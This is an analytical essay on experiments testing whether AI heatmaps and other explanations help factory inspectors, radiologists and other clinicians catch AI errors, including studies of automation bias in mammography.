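The Siemens experiment took place in the summer of 2021 and included every worker available on one shift. The team randomly assigned each worker to see either the score alone or the score with an anomaly map. The scores, the reference photograph and the rest of the screen were the same for both groups. Each worker had 35 minutes to judge 200 boards, of which 28 were defective.

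The radiologists took part online in early 2024. They had the same time limit for 50 X-rays, seven of them with a lesion. One of the two groups saw a Grad-CAM map beside each X-ray. The team told workers and radiologists that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. The workers had an average of 13.8 years of experience, and the radiologists 13.5.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
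|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 22 | 26 | 61 | 52 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Faulty cases found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Sound cases passed | 95.2% | 99.6% | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| Following rate | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruling rate | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The paper reports all of these figures except the share of sound cases passed, which can be calculated from the two rows above it. Balanced accuracy rose by 7.7 points for the workers (95% confidence interval roughly 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points for the radiologists (roughly 1.1 to 8.3), with both intervals calculated from the standard errors. Neither group took measurably longer with the map.

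### Circuit boards: better on right and wrong verdicts

The factory results support the argument that heatmaps let experts check the AI. Workers with the heatmap followed more of the AI's correct verdicts and overruled more of its wrong ones than workers without it, who rejected correct verdicts more than four times as often. Of the 26 workers with the heatmap, 19 had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone.

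The rate at which workers followed the AI's correct verdicts and the rate at which they overruled its wrong ones add up to 179.9% without the map and 195.5% with it. Accepting every verdict would give a total of 100%. Because more trust alone would not have raised the total, the increase means that the map made workers better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

But the overruling figures rest on very few images. The AI made only five errors on the 200 boards, so the 22 workers without the map saw 110 wrong verdicts in total, and the 26 with the map saw 130. At the reported rates, workers accepted 15 of these errors without the map and four with it.

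One board could account for the whole difference if about half the workers misjudged it without the map and nearly all judged it correctly with the map. Senoner and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.007), but their test treats the workers, and not the five boards, as a sample from a larger population. The result is good evidence that other workers would do better with a map on these five errors, but much weaker evidence that they would do better on other errors.

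The AI's errors also seem to have been easy to spot, since even workers without the map overruled 86% of them. These workers had more trouble with correct alarms. On average, they found 23 of the 28 defects, including at least 1.3 of the two that the AI had missed. They therefore found at most 21.7 of the 26 defects that the AI had flagged, so they approved at least four boards despite a correct alarm. Workers with the map approved only about two such boards.

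This is where a map ought to help most. With only a low score, the worker has to search the whole board, while a red patch shows her where to look. But this makes the map a search aid as well as an explanation, and an arrow pointing to the suspicious spot might have worked equally well. Senoner and colleagues can't separate the two effects, because no group received the location in another form. A factory manager doesn't need to care about the difference, but it matters for the claim that workers benefited from seeing the AI's reasons.

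Workers with the map each made about ten more correct decisions out of 200 than workers without it. About seven of these came from accepting sound boards that the AI had cleared but that workers without the map tended to reject. About three came from rejecting defective boards that the AI had flagged. Only about half a decision came from catching the AI's errors. The AI was right on 97.5% of boards, so even perfect overruling couldn't have added much more. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the map helped workers use an accurate AI, but much weaker evidence that it helped them catch the AI's errors.

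### X-rays: fewer false alarms, less overruling

The radiologists with the map and those without it both found 6.3 of the seven lesions on average, more than the AI's five. The whole gain in balanced accuracy came from healthy X-rays, where the map reduced the average radiologist's false alarms from about 14 to about 10 out of 43. Senoner and colleagues attribute the unchanged detection rate to caution, since radiologists report a lesion when in doubt, with or without a map.

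Unlike the factory workers, the radiologists overruled wrong verdicts less often when they had the heatmap. Those with score-only AI overruled 176 of 305 wrong verdicts (58%), and those with the map overruled 132 of 260 (51%). Senoner and colleagues report a significance test for the rise in the following rate (p = 0.001) but none for this fall in the overruling rate. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10. This is only a guide, because each radiologist contributed five decisions and all of them judged the same five X-rays. The fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the rise we would expect if heatmaps helped radiologists check the AI. Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that experts with explainable AI were more likely to overrule wrong verdicts, but this is true only of the factory workers.

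The published averages also put bounds on how often the radiologists overruled each kind of AI error. Radiologists who saw the map overruled, on average, 2.5 of the AI's five wrong verdicts and found 6.3 of the seven lesions. The AI had flagged only five lesions, so they must have found an average of at least 1.3 of the two it missed. They can therefore have overruled an average of at most 1.2 of its three false alarms. The same reasoning for the other group gives the ranges in this table.

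| X-rays | Errors per radiologist, score only | Errors per radiologist, heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 healthy, rightly cleared by the AI | About 12 false alarms | About 8 false alarms |
| 3 healthy, wrongly flagged by the AI | 1.4 to 2.1 false alarms | 1.8 to 2.5 false alarms |
| 7 with a lesion, 5 of them flagged by the AI | 0.7 missed lesions | 0.7 missed lesions |

Radiologists who saw the heatmap agreed with at least 60% of the AI's false alarms. These should be the easiest of the AI's errors to catch with a heatmap, because the radiologist can look at the marked region of a healthy lung and find nothing there. The ranges for radiologists with and without the map overlap, so the map may not have made this worse, but it can't have made them good at recognising a false alarm.

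The improvement came almost entirely from X-rays that the AI had rightly cleared, where a Grad-CAM map offers the least to check. The map may still have given radiologists a legitimate reason to trust the AI. If they saw nothing suspicious at the map's hottest spot, they had some reason to believe that the AI's strongest candidate for a lesion was harmless. Alternatively, the map may only have made the AI look more competent.

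With the heatmap, radiologists accepted 9.7 percentage points more of the AI's right verdicts and 6.9 points more of its wrong ones, which suggests that the main effect was a greater readiness to agree with the AI. The sum of their rates of accepting right verdicts and rejecting wrong ones rose only from 130.1% to 132.9%, compared with a rise of almost 16 points for the factory workers.

If the map did persuade them, it had little effect on the trust they reported. In a questionnaire after the task, agreement that one can trust the AI averaged 3.87 on a seven-point scale without the map and 4.07 with it, a small difference given how widely the answers varied. Both groups rated the AI's performance against their expectations almost identically (4.49 and 4.48). The factory workers reported little more trust with the map than without it (5.04 and 4.86), but those with the map were more favourably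 surprised by the AI's performance (6.08 and 5.00). These self-reports are weak evidence, because workers who had seen only a number still gave the AI 4.59 out of seven for providing clear explanations, not far below the 5.04 from those who had seen the maps.

### What the radiologists' trade was worth

The break-even formula can weigh the radiologists' better following against their worse overruling. With *g* = 9.7 points and *h* = 6.9 points, the break-even error rate is

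$$e^* = \frac{9.7}{9.7 + 6.9} \approx 58\%$$

The AI was wrong on only 10% of the X-rays, so the map raised plain accuracy by 0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9 = 8.0 points, from 70.9% to 79.0%. If the 9.7-point gain when the AI is right and the 6.9-point loss when it is wrong are accurate and don't change with the AI's quality, the map would lower accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 58% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, that is worse than guessing at random, so the map would raise accuracy with any AI that a hospital would consider using.

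This result doesn't depend heavily on the uncertain overruling figure. If the true fall were 20 points instead of 6.9, the break-even error rate would still be 33%. The assumption that radiologists would behave the same way with a worse AI is more doubtful, and so is the assumption that all errors are equally bad. On average, radiologists missed no more lesions with the map than without it, so the observed result is the same however much worse a miss is than a false alarm. But the confidence interval for the detection rate extends about 4.5 points in either direction. If the map really lowered detection by that much, the radiologists would miss one more lesion for about every 13 false alarms they avoided in this set.

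The gain also looks less impressive when compared with the AI's own accuracy. A radiologist who always agreed with the AI would have been right on 90% of the X-rays, 11 percentage points more than the average radiologist with the heatmap. When an AI is more accurate than the people using it, almost anything that makes them agree with it will raise their accuracy. But a radiologist who always agreed with this AI would have missed two of the seven lesions, while the radiologists in the study missed fewer than one on average.

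### Limits of the comparison

Neither experiment with experts included a group without AI. Radiologists who saw only the AI's score had a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, below the AI's own 82.2%, but without such a group it is unclear whether the score helped them, confused them or made no difference. The score was easy to misread. If some radiologists misread it, part of the heatmap's benefit may have come from making the score easier to interpret, which a hospital could also do by showing a plain "lesion" or "no lesion".

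Both sets of images also contained far more faults than experts normally see. Faulty cases made up 14% of each set, whereas Senoner and colleagues cite a rate of about one in 500 for lung nodules on chest X-rays. They argue that the high fault rate probably had little effect on the findings because both groups saw the same images. That makes the comparison between the groups fair, but it doesn't show that the gain would be as large in a hospital. Radiologists who expect many lesions may report more doubtful ones, which leaves more false alarms for a map to prevent. Without the map, the radiologists reported a lesion on almost a third of the healthy X-rays, which in practice would lead to more follow-up scans than a hospital could handle.

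The one-sided significance tests are a smaller problem. A one-sided test can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and it halves the p-value when the result goes that way. Doubling the reported p-values for following and overruling at Siemens gives 0.022 and 0.014, still below the usual limit of 0.05. The regressions for balanced accuracy, whose p-values of 0.001 and 0.01 match two-sided tests, support the same conclusion. But a one-sided test in favour of heatmaps cannot detect harm, and the radiologists' overruling rate is the only result where harm was a real possibility.

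Senoner and colleagues excluded eight of the 56 factory workers under preregistered rules. Six of the eight had run out of time, five without the map and one with it. Excluding slow workers mainly from one group could distort the comparison, but the gain in balanced accuracy is still 8.1 points when all 56 workers are included. The gain in defects found is less robust. One worker with the map was excluded as an outlier for doing very badly, and keeping this worker while applying the other exclusions lowers the gain from 11.0 to 8.6 points, which is no longer significant. For the radiologists, the gain in balanced accuracy ranges from 4.0 to 5.3 points depending on the exclusions, and it loses significance under one combination.

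By chance, the people with heatmaps were more experienced in both experiments, averaging about 15.4 years compared with 11.9. Adjusting for experience barely changed the gains in balanced accuracy, so this difference is unlikely to matter much.

It is harder to judge how far the factory result applies elsewhere, because it comes from one shift at one site, with four types of board and one AI. The researchers also had ties to industry. Senoner signed the 2023 article as chief executive of EthonAI, which makes AI software for factories, and his co-author Torbjørn Netland acknowledges funding from Siemens. According to the paper, the funders had no control over the study. Random assignment and registration limit how much such interests could affect the main comparison, but a replication by an independent team would be valuable.

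### Evidence from other studies

No other team appears to have published a replication of either experiment, but a study of a related task supports the checking argument. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* examines how people without medical training understand written radiology reports. Explanations reduced their errors whether the AI's recommendation was right or wrong. The paper attributes this to self-monitoring, in which an explanation prompts readers to question their own understanding. Self-monitoring differs from inspecting a marked region, but it could also occur when a heatmap leads a radiologist to notice that she has overlooked part of the lung.

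Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, reached the opposite conclusion about wrong advice after five experiments on personnel selection with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. One would expect this contrast if explanations help only when people can verify them. A circuit-board worker can look at a spot on an image and see that a component is missing, but a recruiter can't confirm this way that a candidate will do well.

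Heatmaps aren't guaranteed to help in inspection tasks, even though these tasks give experts something to look at. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps and concludes that the maps can improve performance, but that it is also quite common for them to make no difference or even make performance worse. Benefits were rarer in tasks that focused on the image, as inspection does, than in tasks that focused on the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a wider review, also reports both positive and negative effects of explainability.

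*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on various classification tasks. In the comparison of AI with and without explanations, which covered 7,706 participants, explanations improved task performance slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

Senoner and colleagues found larger gains than that average would suggest. Relative to the variation between participants, the factory gain is about one standard deviation and the radiologists' about half of one, which are conventionally considered large and medium effects. Bias could have inflated the gains, but random assignment and registration make it unlikely to explain the whole factory result. A more likely explanation is that the circuit-board task suited heatmaps unusually well, because a missing component is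 easy to see once a heatmap highlights the spot.

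## The case that heatmaps make wrong advice more convincing

When a heatmap marks an empty space on a circuit board, a worker can see the fault for herself, but a radiologist shown a faint shadow may still be unable to judge it. Critics of heatmaps argue that the marking will then tip her towards the AI's verdict. They say that a heatmap usually marks something even when the verdict is wrong, and that people take a plausible location as evidence for the verdict. They add that heatmaps draw attention away from the rest of the image and can't point to a lesion the AI has missed. In the study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists with a heatmap overruled fewer wrong verdicts than those without one, as the critics would expect, although that difference could be due to chance.

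### Why the map of a wrong verdict can look right

Grad-CAM highlights the image regions that raised the network's score, so a false alarm almost always comes with a highlighted region, often a plausible one. In *Grad-CAM Enabled Breast Cancer Classification with a 3D Inception-ResNet V2*, a study of a network that classifies mammograms (X-rays of the breast), the heatmaps for benign cases often highlighted dense breast tissue without singling out a mass. Dense tissue can obscure tumours, so a radiologist could find such a heatmap convincing whether the network's classification was right or wrong.

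Some heatmaps do stay nearly blank. *Different BI-RADS breast cancer diagnosis using MobileNetV1 and vision transformer* describes a network that sorts mammograms by BI-RADS category, the standard scale for rating how suspicious a breast image looks. On normal images, its heatmaps showed low activation across the whole breast. But this gives little protection against false alarms, because something in a wrongly flagged image must have raised the score, and software that rescales the colours can turn a weak signal bright red.

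A heatmap can also mark a place that looks suspicious in its own right. *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound* shows a seven-millimetre mass that turned out to be harmless dead fatty tissue. The AI rated it as suspicious, and so did nine of the ten radiologists who read the scan, all of whom recommended a biopsy. A heatmap over this mass would have given a radiologist no reason to overrule the AI, because the mass was real and looked suspicious.

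Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against relying on heatmaps in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They discuss a heatmap for pneumonia on a chest X-ray. The hot region contains lung tissue, blood vessels and part of the heart's outline, and the map doesn't show which of these the network used. The network may instead have responded to a texture that came from the X-ray machine. The reader has to decide what the map means, and Ghassemi and her co-authors argue that people tend to interpret it favourably, assuming that the network used the feature they would have used.

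If they are right, an expert's knowledge can make the problem worse. A radiologist who sees a red patch over a hazy area remembers that early pneumonia can look like this and assumes the network reasoned the same way, when she supplied the reasoning herself. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of explainability in clinical software, describes the related risk that clinicians could mistake a correlation the AI has found for a cause. It also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

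### When the map gives the AI away

Defenders of heatmaps can reply that some maps look plainly wrong. If the red patch lies on the lettering in the corner of the X-ray, the radiologist has a good reason to distrust the AI's verdict. She would not have had that reason if the AI had shown her only a score.

How much this helps depends on how often right and wrong verdicts come with plausible maps. Senoner and colleagues' chest X-ray AI raised eight alerts, five of which were right. At that rate, 800 alerts would include 500 right ones and 300 wrong ones. To illustrate, we can use invented percentages and assume that the map falls on a plausible place in 90% of the right alerts and 70% of the wrong ones.

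| | Right alerts (500) | Wrong alerts (300) | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible map | 450 | 210 | 68% |
| Implausible map | 50 | 90 | 36% |

Before looking at the map, the radiologist should think an alert 62.5% likely to be right. A plausible map should raise this only to 68%, while an implausible one should lower it to 36%. The odds that an alert is right change by the ratio of the two percentages:

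$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{plausible})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{plausible})} = \frac{500}{300}\times\frac{0.9}{0.7} \approx 2.1$$

If wrong alerts had plausible maps as often as right ones, the ratio would be 1 and the map should not change her mind.

Suppose that with score-only AI she follows 400 of the right alerts and overrules 150 of the wrong ones, for a total of 550 right decisions. With the map, she rejects every alert whose map looks implausible and accepts all the others. She now follows 450 right alerts but overrules only 90 wrong ones, for a total of 540. The map carries real information, but she makes more mistakes with it because she lets a plausible map replace her own judgment. If she rejected the alerts with implausible maps and judged the rest as carefully as before, she would follow 360 right alerts and overrule 195 wrong ones, for a total of 555.

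In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends something close to this second rule. He writes that a saliency map shows where but not why, and can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing. He wants radiologists to treat the map as a prompt to look again and never as reassurance.

Real maps can also be less informative than the invented ones. In the benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, correct verdicts on tubes and pacemakers usually came with implausible maps.

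Systematic bias should be the easiest fault for a heatmap to expose, because a network that has learnt to rely on something other than the disease should produce maps that mark it in case after case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians can use such maps to detect bias. They showed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to AI predictions with explanations and 231 to predictions alone.

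With the standard model and its heatmaps, the clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above their baseline. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. Because the groups were large and randomly assigned, this is strong evidence against the reply. It isn't evidence that heatmaps make wrong advice more convincing, because the clinicians who saw heatmaps did not do worse than those who didn't. The participants were also not radiologists, and some may not have recognised that a marked region was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

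An expert has to look at a heatmap to recognise that it is implausible. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* points out that whether a person went back to the original evidence can't be inferred from her final decision, so some researchers record where people look. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked the gaze of physicians who received safe and unsafe AI recommendations. The physicians did not pay more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

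*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports the same pattern in a physical simulation of an intensive-care unit. Physicians paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones and stopped them more often, though not always. Their attention to the explanations did not differ between the two. They seem to have noticed problems by comparing the recommendation with what they knew about the patient, and not to have consulted the explanation afterward. This finding may not fully apply to inspection tasks, because a treatment recommendation and its explanation occupy different parts of a screen, whereas a radiologist can hardly avoid seeing a heatmap laid over an X-ray.

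### A highlight in the wrong place

Because the heatmap is hard to ignore, it creates a different problem by taking time away from the rest of the image. Romy Müller, David Reindel and Yannick Stadtfeld investigated this in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, with two experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants decided whether a mould contained any faulty bars. They always saw whether the AI had classified the mould as faulty, and in half of the experiment each participant also saw a heatmap highlighting the areas that led to this classification.

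The highlights made participants faster. Participants made fewer errors than with the verdict alone when the AI had detected the fault and highlighted it, but more when the highlight marked an intact area and the fault was somewhere else. Eye tracking showed that this was because participants with highlights spent less time searching the rest of the mould, so they looked at the real fault less often. Müller and colleagues conclude that such explanations can discourage people from putting effort into their own analysis, although individuals differed a great deal.

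The experiments support the claim about attention well, because the eye movements, speed and errors are all consistent with it. The evidence is weaker for the claim that heatmaps make wrong verdicts convincing. A mould with a misplaced highlight did contain a fault, so the verdict of "faulty" was right and only the map was wrong. A participant who looked at the marked bar, found it intact and passed the mould had rejected correct advice. That is under-reliance on the verdict, even though it came from trusting the highlight too much.

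This participant also did what defenders of heatmaps recommend. She checked the marked place, found no sign of what the AI claimed, and overruled it. Her mistake was not searching the whole mould, which was the only way to find out whether the AI's verdict was wrong or just its heatmap.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often heatmaps miss the defect or lesion. On a circuit board, an anomaly map usually marks a missing component precisely. On chest X-rays, the benchmark by Saporta and colleagues showed that Grad-CAM often misses lung lesions that the network has correctly detected. With maps like these, the harms that Müller and colleagues observed would not be rare.

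### Cancers that the AI misses

Narrowed attention does the most harm when the AI has cleared an image that contains a lesion. A heatmap can still help a little if the lesion raised the score but left it below the threshold, because Grad-CAM may mark the lesion faintly. If the network didn't respond to the lesion at all, the map won't mark it and may mark something harmless instead.

An eye-tracking study published in July 2026 by Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham illustrates the danger. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) says the study compared reading with and without AI on 60 mammograms, including 14 with a false negative from the AI and 14 with a false positive. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% when the AI gave a false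 negative. Across the 14 such cases, the typical reader therefore found ten cancers alone and only five or six with the AI. Readers also made fewer and shorter fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) on these images.

*Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on mammography, describes an AI that placed prompts on suspicious spots. The prompts also took up time, with readers spending 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none. False alarms had subtler effects on how readers looked at the images. In cases where the AI raised a false alarm, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 seconds without it.

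The study compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of showing a location. A system that gave only a score and cleared the same mammograms might have done just as much harm. The study is best read as a measure of how much harm a wrong "no lesion" can do without a heatmap, and therefore how much harm a heatmap would have to prevent.

The problem also arose with computer-aided detection (CAD), a forerunner of today's AI that marked suspicious places on medical images. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which radiologists with CAD were more likely to miss abnormalities on mammograms that the software had also missed. Other research found that CAD helped with cancers that were fairly easy to detect but lowered sensitivity for difficult ones, where radiologists relied more on the marks because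 they were unsure.

### Heatmaps and wrong suggestions in mammography

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also ran their own experiment to test directly whether a heatmap changes how radiologists respond to wrong advice on mammograms. They recruited 92 radiologists, about two thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe, who worked online on their own screens. Each rated both breasts in 15 examinations, for 30 decisions per person and 2,760 in total. The ratings ran from BI-RADS 1 (nothing to report) to BI-RADS 5 (cancer very likely).

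The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the team had made them up so that 22 of the 30 were right and eight were wrong. Of the wrong ones, six were off by one category and two by two, half too high and half too low. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand over the area most likely to count as diseased, with green for no expected cancer, yellow for a low probability and red for a high one. Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion and another to see the heatmap.

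The team randomly assigned participants to seven groups. One group had only the suggestions, another also had the heatmaps, and a third had both plus a bar chart of features such as the shape and density of the finding. The other four groups had all of these aids, and three of them first watched a video that praised AI, criticised it or did both.

Wrong suggestions had a large effect on the radiologists' ratings, which were right in 78% of cases when the suggestion was right and in 28% when it was wrong. The radiologists rated the breast too low in 73% of cases where the suggestion was too low, and too high in 58% of cases where it was too high. Falsely reassuring suggestions thus misled them somewhat more often than falsely alarming ones, in line with the eye-tracking results. Some of this agreement will be coincidence, because the team didn't ask for a rating before the radiologists could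 open the suggestion. But the radiologists were right in 61% of the cases where they never opened it, so coincidence is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 28%.

Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly between the three explanation groups, and the videos made no significant difference either. Ignoring the heatmaps doesn't explain this, because the radiologists opened them in 83% of the cases where they could and kept them open for 13% of the examination time, or about ten seconds. They looked at the bar charts for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

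The radiologists opened the heatmap before the suggestion in 52% of cases and after it in only 9%. Many of them seem to have used the map as a guide to where to look, whereas the claim that a map makes a suggestion more convincing assumes that people see the map as a justification for it. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suspect that the maps served as a shortcut that let people ignore other parts of the breast.

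The heatmaps gave the radiologists little help in checking the wrong suggestions, because these had the wrong category but the right location. If the AI rates a mass as category 4 when it should be 3, a heatmap that marks the mass is still accurate. Radiologists took longer when they rejected a wrong suggestion and gave the right rating, averaging 89 seconds compared with 79 seconds overall.

The experiment was also too small to establish that heatmaps have no effect. If the seven groups were about equal in size, only about 13 radiologists had no heatmap, and they made about 105 decisions with wrong advice. The margin of error for a comparison with an equally large group is about 12 percentage points either way, even if we treat every decision as independent. Heatmaps could therefore have raised or lowered the acceptance of wrong advice by ten percentage points without the effect being detected.

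An experiment with brain scans also found that adding a heatmap made little difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The gain after adding the map was about seven correct readings out of 875 and wasn't statistically significant. Because overall accuracy combines cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, the map could have slightly reduced accuracy on the wrong predictions without lowering the total.

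### The study in which heatmaps halved automation bias

The best result for heatmaps in mammography comes from a study that Pesapane himself led with Latronico and colleagues, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (*European Radiology*, 2026). Six breast radiologists, two with little experience, two with a medium amount and two with a lot, read 200 mammograms between March and June 2024. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that they read the mammograms first without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions.

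The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category without telling the radiologists. That made 60 manipulated cases, or 360 readings by the six radiologists in each session with AI. In half of these readings, the radiologist saw the recommendation before deciding, and the researchers counted following it as automation bias. In the other half, she saw it after a first reading, and they counted it as anchoring bias if she gave up a correct first impression for the wrong recommendation.

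| Readings with a wrong recommendation | Biased decisions, AI alone | Biased decisions, AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown first, all six radiologists | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI shown second, all six radiologists | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |
| AI shown first, the two least experienced | 41.7% | 20.0% |
| AI shown first, the two most experienced | 30.0% | about 17% |

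Both kinds of bias fell by about half. The fall in anchoring bias is particularly useful evidence because the people affected had already reached the right answer, so coincidental agreement can't explain it. The heatmaps seem to have helped the least experienced radiologists most, bringing them almost level with the most experienced. But each of these groups had only two people, so one unusual reader could produce this pattern. With the heatmap, wrong recommendations still misled the radiologists in nearly one case in five.

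The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In the raw counts in the table, the odds of a biased decision with the heatmap were 0.38 times the odds without it. A statistical model that adjusted for other factors gave an odds ratio of 0.56 for automation bias (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). An odds ratio of 0.56 would reduce a rate of 36% to about 24%, a worthwhile fall of about a third.

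The order of the sessions is a more serious concern. AuntMinnieEurope calls the three conditions sequential and mentions no randomisation of their order. If all six radiologists saw the heatmaps last, they had already read every mammogram twice and worked with an AI that was wrong in at least 30% of cases, which may have made them suspicious of it. A month's gap makes it harder to remember individual images, but it doesn't undo practice or restore lost trust. Part of the improvement could therefore have occurred in a third session even without heatmaps.

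The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heatmaps look more useful than they would be with the AI's own errors. Grad-CAM computes its map from the network, so changing the displayed category afterwards doesn't change the map. Unless the team made new maps to match the altered categories, each manipulated case paired a wrong recommendation with the map for the original one. If the researchers lowered the category of a suspicious mass, for example, the radiologist would have seen a reassuring recommendation beside a map that still clearly marked the mass. When an AI makes its own mistake, the map comes from the same computation as the mistake and is less likely to contradict it.

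On the cases that the researchers had not manipulated, the radiologists' accuracy rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. This is evidence against the heatmaps having just made the radiologists distrust all of the AI's advice. It doesn't show whether the heatmaps made correct advice more helpful, because the comparison is with no AI rather than with AI without heatmaps.

### Two mammography studies, two results

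The studies by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues and by Pesapane and colleagues both gave radiologists BI-RADS recommendations that were deliberately wrong in a little under a third of cases, mostly by one category. However, one study found no effect of heatmaps and the other found a large benefit.

| | Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Pesapane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 92, in seven groups | 6, each in every condition |
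| Comparison | Between people, randomly assigned | Within people, in successive sessions |
| Heatmaps | Drawn by a radiologist, opened with a click | Computed with Grad-CAM, overlaid on the mammogram |
| Wrong recommendations | 8 of 30 | 60 of 200 |
| Result compared | Errors across all decisions | Biased decisions after wrong recommendations |

The last row explains much of the difference. Only 27% of the suggestions in the experiment of Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues were wrong. If heatmaps had reduced the acceptance of those suggestions by 18 percentage points, as they did in the raw counts of Pesapane and colleagues, the overall error rate would have fallen by 0.27 × 18, or about five points. With 13 radiologists and 30 decisions each, the margin of error for a comparison of two groups is about seven points. The experiment could therefore easily have missed an effect as large as the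 one in Pesapane and colleagues' data, and the two results don't contradict each other statistically.

The true effect is probably smaller than Pesapane and colleagues found, because practice may have influenced their results and the altered recommendations contradicted the unaltered maps. Random assignment protects the earlier experiment from the effects of practice, which is a reason to take its null result seriously even though the experiment was small.

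The radiologists and their working conditions also differed. Pesapane and colleagues studied breast radiologists, who had a heatmap in front of them throughout the third session. More than half of the participants in the earlier experiment read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and they typically closed the heatmap after a few seconds. Someone who glances at a map to see where to look, and then opens the AI's suggestion, may never compare the two. To catch a wrong category using a heatmap, a radiologist has to notice that the category is too high or too low for what the map marks, which takes familiarity with mammograms and time.

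Neither study found that heatmaps made radiologists accept more wrong advice. In mammography, then, radiologists are influenced mainly by the recommendation itself, and it is unclear how much a heatmap can counteract that influence. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 review, found only 14 eligible studies of such explanations, few of which tested them with readers. A larger experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning radiologists to AI with or without heatmaps, using the AI's own mistakes and the heatmaps it produced for them.

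## How the type of explanation changes the effect

The mammography experiments compared AI advice with and without a heatmap. An AI can also explain its advice by drawing a box around the suspicious area, describing the area in words or showing a typical case of the disease. Some experiments vary only the explanation and keep the quality of the advice constant, which helps separate the effects of heatmaps from those of explanations in general.

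### A marked region or a typical case

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays in an experiment that *Radiology* published in November 2024. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), 220 physicians took part, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight X-rays, first alone and then with a suggested diagnosis from a simulated AI, which was right in six cases and wrong in two.

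One group of physicians received local explanations, which point to features of the case at hand. Here, these were boxes around the area of concern. The other group received global explanations, which refer to how the AI decides in general. They saw an X-ray typical of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the patient's X-ray similar to it.

| Final diagnoses that were right | With a box | With a typical case | Difference |
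|---|---|---|---|
| After a right suggestion | 92.8% | 85.3% | +7.5 points |
| After a wrong suggestion | 23.6% | 26.1% | −2.5 points |

With these differences, the break-even error rate is 7.5/(7.5 + 2.5), or 75%. At the experiment's error rate of 25%, the box raised accuracy by 0.75 × 7.5 − 0.25 × 2.5 = 5.0 points compared with the typical case. On this calculation, the box would be the better choice with any AI a hospital might consider using.

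The loss of 2.5 points is very uncertain. If the groups were about equal in size, each made only about 220 decisions after a wrong suggestion, so the margin of error is about eight points either way. If the true loss were ten points, the break-even error rate would be 43%. The formula still does not account for some errors doing more harm than others, or for changes in physicians' behaviour.

A more serious limitation is that no group saw the suggestion without an explanation. The box may have helped physicians follow correct suggestions, or the typical case may have discouraged them from doing so. Comparing X-rays of two patients takes effort, and any visible difference could seem like a reason to doubt the AI. The boxes were also placed more accurately than many heatmaps would be, because radiologists on the team drew them.

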